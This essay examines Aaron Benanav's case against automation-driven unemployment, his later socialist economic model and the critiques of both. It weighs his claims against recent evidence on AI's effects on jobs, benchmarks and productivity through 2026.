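Suppose a neighborhood of 1,000 adults shares its cleaning and child care, which together take 3,000 hours a week. An equal division would give everyone three hours, and nobody would have to clean for a living so that others could do as they pleased. Benanav would also take account of abilities and inclinations, so people who enjoy looking after children could do more of that and less cleaning. But if too few people choose cleaning, the neighborhood would have to rotate the work, reward it with shorter hours or compel people to do it. It would also have to decide what happens to someone who refuses, since everyone's needs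 are guaranteed.

Balakrishnan complains that Benanav avoids the problem of distributing unpleasant work, and *Book Review* finds him slightly blithe in assuming that people will simply agree. The complaint is fair, because the principle that nobody should do such jobs for life rules out the present arrangement but doesn't determine what should replace it.

The realm of freedom would include study, art, exploration and other activities that are not quite work or leisure. Post-scarcity in this sense requires security more than limitless goods. Horgan takes abundance to mean a shared stock of public goods from which nobody can be excluded, which would give people good reason to stop worrying about making a living. Her reading is closer to the text than that of Balakrishnan, who mocks the idea as a call for people to change their values.

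Benanav's whole scheme is a way of sharing necessary work, and Workers' Liberty correctly takes him to mean that some drudgery will always remain. Lordan is therefore wrong to say, in the Dublin Review of Books, that Benanav shares a vision in which "the necessity of work has vanished". The book's publicity may have encouraged the mistake. Benanav's website still carries a description of the book as saving "the positive vision of a world without work".

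### The conquest of production

Benanav calls the necessary political step the "conquest of production". It means taking investment decisions away from private owners, so that they can no longer stage a capital strike, and replacing private property and monetary exchange with planned cooperation.

He looks for people who might do this in the protests and strikes since 2008. Industrial workers are now too small a share of the workforce to speak for society, but modern supply chains keep little in stock, so people outside the factories can cause great disruption by blocking roads or ports. But the book describes the historic labor movement as "thoroughly defeated", and he told the New Statesman that he expected the left to grow stronger over the following decade but was not optimistic that it would succeed. He values a positive vision partly because he saw Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest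 movement against inequality, disperse without one.

Balakrishnan considers the plan impossible on Benanav's own terms. If slow growth has scattered workers into insecure service jobs, they have no common workplace from which to seize anything. A takeover would have to happen nearly everywhere at once and meet little effective resistance. This is the most damaging objection to the book's politics, because blockading a port can stop goods from moving but doesn't give people the skills and organization to run the port and the factories that supply it.

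Balakrishnan would rather see a political party unite the great majority against the rich and use the state to bring in heavier taxes, public ownership and UBI. His plan has the advantage of not depending on workers' position in production, but a government that carried it out would face the same capital strike. Workers' Liberty proposes a possible defense, nationalizing the banks, and criticizes Benanav for suggesting no such transitional measures and no political organization beyond social movements. Barker is more forgiving. He says nobody in 2020 could name a group with both the interest and the capacity to transcend capitalism, but nobody in 1926 could have foreseen the 1930s and 1940s either.

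### Benanav's later model

Benanav returned to these problems in two New Left Review essays of 2025, both titled "Beyond Capitalism". The second, cited here in its Spanish version, *Más allá del capitalismo—2* (Benanav, 2025), describes institutions for an economy with many goals besides profit. He now keeps markets, both for consumers and between firms, and makes UBI and free basic services a condition of the whole system. These are large changes from the book, which called for abolishing monetary exchange and warned the left against making UBI its goal.

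The new model separates consumption from production by giving each its own digital currency. Someone who buys bread pays in credits, which then disappear. The bakery receives points according to its share of consumer spending and uses them to buy flour, rent ovens and hire staff. Nobody can exchange points for credits, and unspent points expire, so the bakery cannot accumulate profit. Funding for new ovens or a second shop comes from an Investment Board that includes elected representatives of workers in the industry, along with consumers, communities and experts. The public sets aside points for investment in every cycle, so no private owner can withhold them.

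In this model, cleaners, cooks and carers belong to Technical Associations, which resemble guilds or unions and train them, hire them out and pay them. A clinic that needs cleaners pays the association in points, and the cleaners receive credits on top of their basic income. The basic income lets people refuse bad work without going hungry, and the credits give them a reason to accept it. But cleaning becomes a paid occupation again, which some people might do all their lives, and this moves away from the book's ideal of shared duties.

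Benanav also no longer relies on people agreeing. In his conference slides, *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (2025), he calls investment the core of the model and says he wants procedures that still work when people permanently disagree about the way forward. Balakrishnan had objected that the book's "overlapping partial plans" were too weak to deal with climate change. The new model assigns tasks such as decarbonization to committees that coordinate several industries.

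In *Beyond capitalism*, a report for the Autonomy Institute, Benanav (2026) proposes a transition through a series of major reforms, each of which would shift the balance of power and make the next one possible. This partly meets Workers' Liberty's demand for transitional measures. With this proposal he also concedes much of Balakrishnan's case, because reforms now come before the end of capitalism and help to bring it about. But the early reforms would have to succeed while private owners still controlled most investment, and by Benanav's own account, a capital strike defeated the Meidner Plan under those conditions.

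## Whether the argument holds for AI

Benanav published his book two years before ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that started a new round of predictions about mass joblessness. He argues that machines did not cause the shortage of good jobs since the 1970s, that they will not soon cause mass unemployment, and that slow growth discourages firms from automating. The first claim covers 1970 to 2020, so more recent AI can test only the other two.

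### What the book says about future technology

Benanav is more confident about the past than about the future. In the opening chapter, he says new technologies will "certainly" destroy more jobs. He asks only whether they have sped up job destruction, and slowed job creation, so much that growing numbers of people are already permanently unemployed. He answers no, but only as of 2020. He also names a technology that could change this answer: artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It might end many occupations at once and leave large numbers of people unable to sell their labor at any price.

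Benanav draws on the economist Wassily Leontief's reasoning. Modern technology raised output enormously but still required human workers, and producers decided what to make based on how those workers spent their wages. If a breakthrough ended the need for workers, much of the population would have nothing to spend, and markets would no longer respond to what those people wanted. Benanav accepts this logic but disagrees with the automation theorists about whether the breakthrough has already happened.

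Three chapters later, Benanav sounds more certain, writing that the labor-market crisis the automation theorists expect "will not take place". He expects workers to keep moving into services, which would grow from 50 percent of world employment to 70 or 80 percent by mid-century. This assumes that services will keep absorbing workers for another thirty years, but nothing in the first chapter rules out a technology that would stop that from happening.

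In the second essay, Benanav says it is unclear whether robots that sew clothes, make shoes and assemble electronics are ten or twenty years away, and that they may never appear on any scale. Balakrishnan quotes this, Benanav's best-known remark about timing, as a concession about automation in general, but Benanav was writing only about these kinds of work. Machines have trouble handling cloth and tiny parts, and he dates the last major innovation in sewing to the Singer machine of the 1850s.

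The same passage contains a precedent that weakens his forecast. Uneven ground and the seasons made farming hard to mechanize for centuries. In the 1940s, synthetic fertilizers, hybrid crops and better machinery overcame those obstacles, and farms began to shed workers quickly. Most of the world's workers were still in agriculture in 1983, but only a quarter were by the time he wrote. Benanav adds that nothing in the labor market guaranteed an equal number of new jobs elsewhere. A sector can therefore be hard to mechanize for a long time and then change within a generation, and his forecast depends on services remaining hard to mechanize.

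The claim that slow growth discourages automation is less clear. Horgan, in *Android paranoia*, takes Benanav to mean that economic conditions make automation unlikely. Balakrishnan reads him as saying that there are plenty of new technologies but too little profit in adopting them. The first essay partly supports both readings, since the fall in investment it describes would include investment in new machines. But Benanav also describes firms that must keep raising productivity or fail, and Chinese companies rushing to install robots as wages rise. So stagnation might slow automation on average without protecting any particular job.

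### The objection that he underrates AI

The Workers' Liberty reviewer makes the objection most directly, complaining that Benanav has "virtually nothing to say" about recent developments in automation and AI. The reviewer thinks this helped Benanav avoid being taken in by exaggerated claims, but also meant he did not discuss how new technology changes the skills employers look for, or how workplace conflict affects their readiness to adopt it. The reviewer expects adoption to be uneven across industries, with jobs lost and created at different speeds.

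The reviewer in *Book Review* does not share the worry, and holds that no amount of machine learning or robotics can rescue capitalism from its tendency to stagnate. Even if that is true, AI might still replace many workers without reviving growth.

Balakrishnan's warning that automation in a stagnant economy would cause "devastating job loss" applies to AI, although he does not predict a breakthrough in it. Suppose output grows by 1.5 percent a year and productivity by 1 percent, so employment grows by 0.5 percent. If AI raises productivity growth to 4 percent and output growth stays at 1.5 percent, employment falls by 2.5 percent a year, and more than a fifth of jobs disappear within a decade.

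Whether output growth would stay slow depends on why it was slow. If the main cause is overcapacity, as in the 2020 book, higher productivity would mostly mean fewer workers, and Balakrishnan's argument holds. If the main cause is the low productivity of services, as in Benanav's 2023 revision, AI that made services more efficient would remove it, and output could rise along with productivity if people had the income to buy the extra services. The revised theory is therefore less vulnerable to Balakrishnan's objection. But continued stagnation then depends on what machines can do in services, the subject Workers' Liberty accused Benanav of leaving out.

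### Benanav on chatbots

Benanav took up that subject in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a New Statesman article, *The revolution will not be brought to you by ChatGPT* (Benanav, 2023). He attacks two forecasts. The first is the 47 percent estimate he had cited in the book, which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published in 2013. Ten years later, he points out, employers were short of workers and productivity was still growing slowly. The second is a similar figure, 49 percent, which OpenAI researchers had recently produced for language models combined with complementary software.

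Benanav objects to the method. Both teams asked computer experts which tasks a machine could do, then used O*NET, a database of American job requirements, to find which occupations contained those tasks. Frey and Osborne had adapted the technique from studies of which jobs might move overseas. Benanav explained in *Chatbots Won't Take Many Jobs*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, that a worker abroad still has a human mind, so the technique is much less informative about computers. The database also treats a job as the same everywhere, but while Volkswagen was adding robots to its assembly lines in the 2010s, Toyota was removing them so that its factories could respond faster to changes in sales.

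When OECD researchers recalculated the Frey–Osborne figure in 2016, allowing for this variety, they put fewer than 10 percent of American jobs at risk. Benanav expected the OpenAI figure to shrink in the same way, to "10 per cent of jobs or less". He was reasoning by analogy with the earlier correction, not estimating what language models can do. He also gives no time span. Losing a tenth of all jobs would mean losing about half a percent a year over twenty years, but more than 3 percent a year over three. Benanav writes that a healthy economy could handle such a change but that ours isn't healthy, which removes much of the reassurance.

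The 49 percent figure is easy to misread, and Benanav has described it in three ways. In the article, it is the share of jobs under threat. In a 2025 text, it is the share of workers' tasks that language models could affect. In the Tech Won't Save Us interview, he says more carefully that 49 percent of jobs would have at least half of their tasks taken over. He argues that even those jobs need not disappear. Teachers, for example, do very different things from the teachers of a century ago, and there are more of them.

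He makes a similar point about programming, which he thought ChatGPT would affect most, along with technical and legal writing. If each programmer becomes 20 percent more productive and customers want no more software, employers need about a sixth fewer programmers. If cheaper software leads customers to buy 20 percent more, employers need the same number of programmers as before. Nobody could know in advance which would happen, and in the interview he admits that the future is very hard to predict.

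Benanav was less cautious about the technology. Following the AI critic Gary Marcus, he called hallucination, language models' tendency to state falsehoods as fact, a fundamental limit that no amount of training data would remove. He extended this argument in a preface to the book's Brazilian edition. In *Is the AI Bubble About to Burst?*, Benanav (2025) says that neural networks generalize poorly beyond their training data and "fail at basic reasoning tasks", and he predicts that the investment bubble will inevitably burst.

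The preface also predicts that AI will make work worse without making it scarce. Benanav uses Uber as his example. Taxi drivers used to earn more because they knew their city, but satellite navigation gave that knowledge to anyone with a car. Language models might likewise make skill less valuable in programming, graphic design and legal research, since early studies found that they helped less-skilled workers most. Employers could also use AI to monitor people more closely. Firms that can't see how hard someone is working often pay a little extra to secure effort and loyalty, and better surveillance would let them stop paying it.

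### What AI could do by late 2026

Benanav's technical claims have aged much worse than his criticism of the forecasting methods. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its Fable model had reached 41.3 percent.

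This is better evidence than the exposure estimates because it is based on finished work rather than experts' guesses about what a machine might do. It also shows that hallucination does not set the limit on what AI can do, since a system can complete a large share of paid projects to a professional standard while still making mistakes, as human freelancers do.

However, the index covers only work that people can do remotely and hand over as a finished product, and the best agent still fell short on more than half of it. A job usually also involves finding out what a client wants, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility when something goes wrong. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls predicting job automation from benchmarks fundamentally flawed, and cites GDPval, a costly OpenAI test built from realistic job tasks, as an example. AI systems were already matching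 or beating professionals on nearly half of that test's tasks in 2025, without any general collapse in employment. The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months casts doubt on Benanav's figure of "10 per cent or less", but isn't enough to establish a more accurate one.

### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), whose lead author, Brynjolfsson, was one of the writers Benanav originally criticized. The paper uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI and compares how employment changed in each group for workers of different ages.

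They found no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

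The losses were largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. One would expect this if AI were replacing beginners, who have textbook knowledge but little experience.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for the education an occupation requires. It is also wider in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Still, the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. AI seems likely to be part of the explanation, though the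 study can't show how large a part.

The researchers' main measure of exposure comes from the published version of the OpenAI study whose method Benanav had ridiculed, partly because its authors had asked a language model to rate the tasks. He was right to attack those ratings as an unreliable forecast of how many jobs will vanish. But they seem to have been useful for ranking occupations, since young workers' employment fell in the groups rated most exposed.

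Other researchers disagree about the wider pattern. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, a review, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. It cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found in a government survey that unemployment had risen less in occupations more exposed to AI. That survey is much smaller than the payroll data, so it provides little evidence about narrow age groups. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent in early 2026 and says AI may be partly responsible.

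Benanav's forecast of no mass unemployment has held so far. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, also supports his distinction between tasks and jobs, suggesting that AI may take over many tasks without taking over the jobs themselves. His expectation that AI would mainly worsen existing jobs fits the payroll data less well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted by employing fewer young people, not by cutting base pay.

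### Telling automation from stagnation

A count of lost jobs can't by itself show whether machines or slow growth are to blame. Imagine an industry that processes insurance claims and employs 100,000 people. At first its output grows by 3 percent a year and its productivity by 2 percent, so it adds jobs. Then one of two things happens:

| | Output growth | Productivity growth | Employment growth |
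|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 3% | 2% | +1% |
| AI speeds up the work | 3% | 5% | −2% |
| Customers stop buying more insurance | 0% | 2% | −2% |

About 2,000 people lose their jobs in the first year either way, so employment alone doesn't distinguish automation from stagnation. The difference appears in the other two columns, because automation raises productivity growth while stagnation lowers output growth.

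The payroll study has no output figures, so it can't fill in those columns, but it does offer a partial substitute. A firm whose sales are growing slowly would probably hire fewer people of most kinds. In earlier editions, the researchers allowed for shocks to each firm and still found that young workers' employment in exposed occupations had fallen relative to other occupations, by 13 percent in data to July 2025 and by 16 percent in data to September. Slow growth alone does not easily explain why the same employers would avoid hiring junior programmers in particular.

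Slow hiring is no longer good evidence of stagnation unless output has slowed as well. An essay published by SCRIPTS, a Berlin research group, attributes the trouble in labor markets to slow job creation rather than rapid job destruction, and says that young people suffer most from it. Benanav makes the same diagnosis. In the study's payroll data, the gap for young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. This looks like slow job creation, but a firm that buys AI software and stops recruiting beginners is also automating.

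For the economy as a whole, the productivity figures do not yet look like rapid automation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 percent in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the previous two years. A rate of about 2 percent is hard to reconcile with machines taking over most work. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a more hopeful view from Brynjolfsson, who says that productivity growth doubled in 2025. He thinks firms have entered a "harvest phase", in which they begin to profit from years of learning to use a new technology. If he is right, productivity growth should keep rising.

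Benanav would welcome the low figure, since he told Tech Won't Save Us that productivity is how we measure technology's progress in the economy. But he thinks the shift into services hid the effects of computers in the national average, and it could hide the effects of AI too. Output and hours worked in the industries that use AI most, such as software and customer support, would be more informative. If output there kept growing while hours fell, the automation theorists would have their first strong case.

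Recent events count most against Benanav's idea that slow growth discourages automation. Benanav himself describes the immense sums that Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI have put into AI and data centers. For these investments to pay off, he says, productivity would have to rise as fast as it did in Japan and China when they were rapidly catching up with richer countries. Stagnation may even have encouraged the boom, if investors with few good opportunities elsewhere were drawn to the one industry that promised high returns.

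Benanav could reply that slow growth holds back the firms that would have to adopt AI, as distinct from those that build it. He has good reason to think so for industrial robots, because programming, fitting and maintaining a robot typically costs three times as much as the robot itself, an expense that makes sense only for large firms with standardized products. But many office workers can start using a chatbot without that expense, and according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the share of American workers using AI has approached 50 percent.
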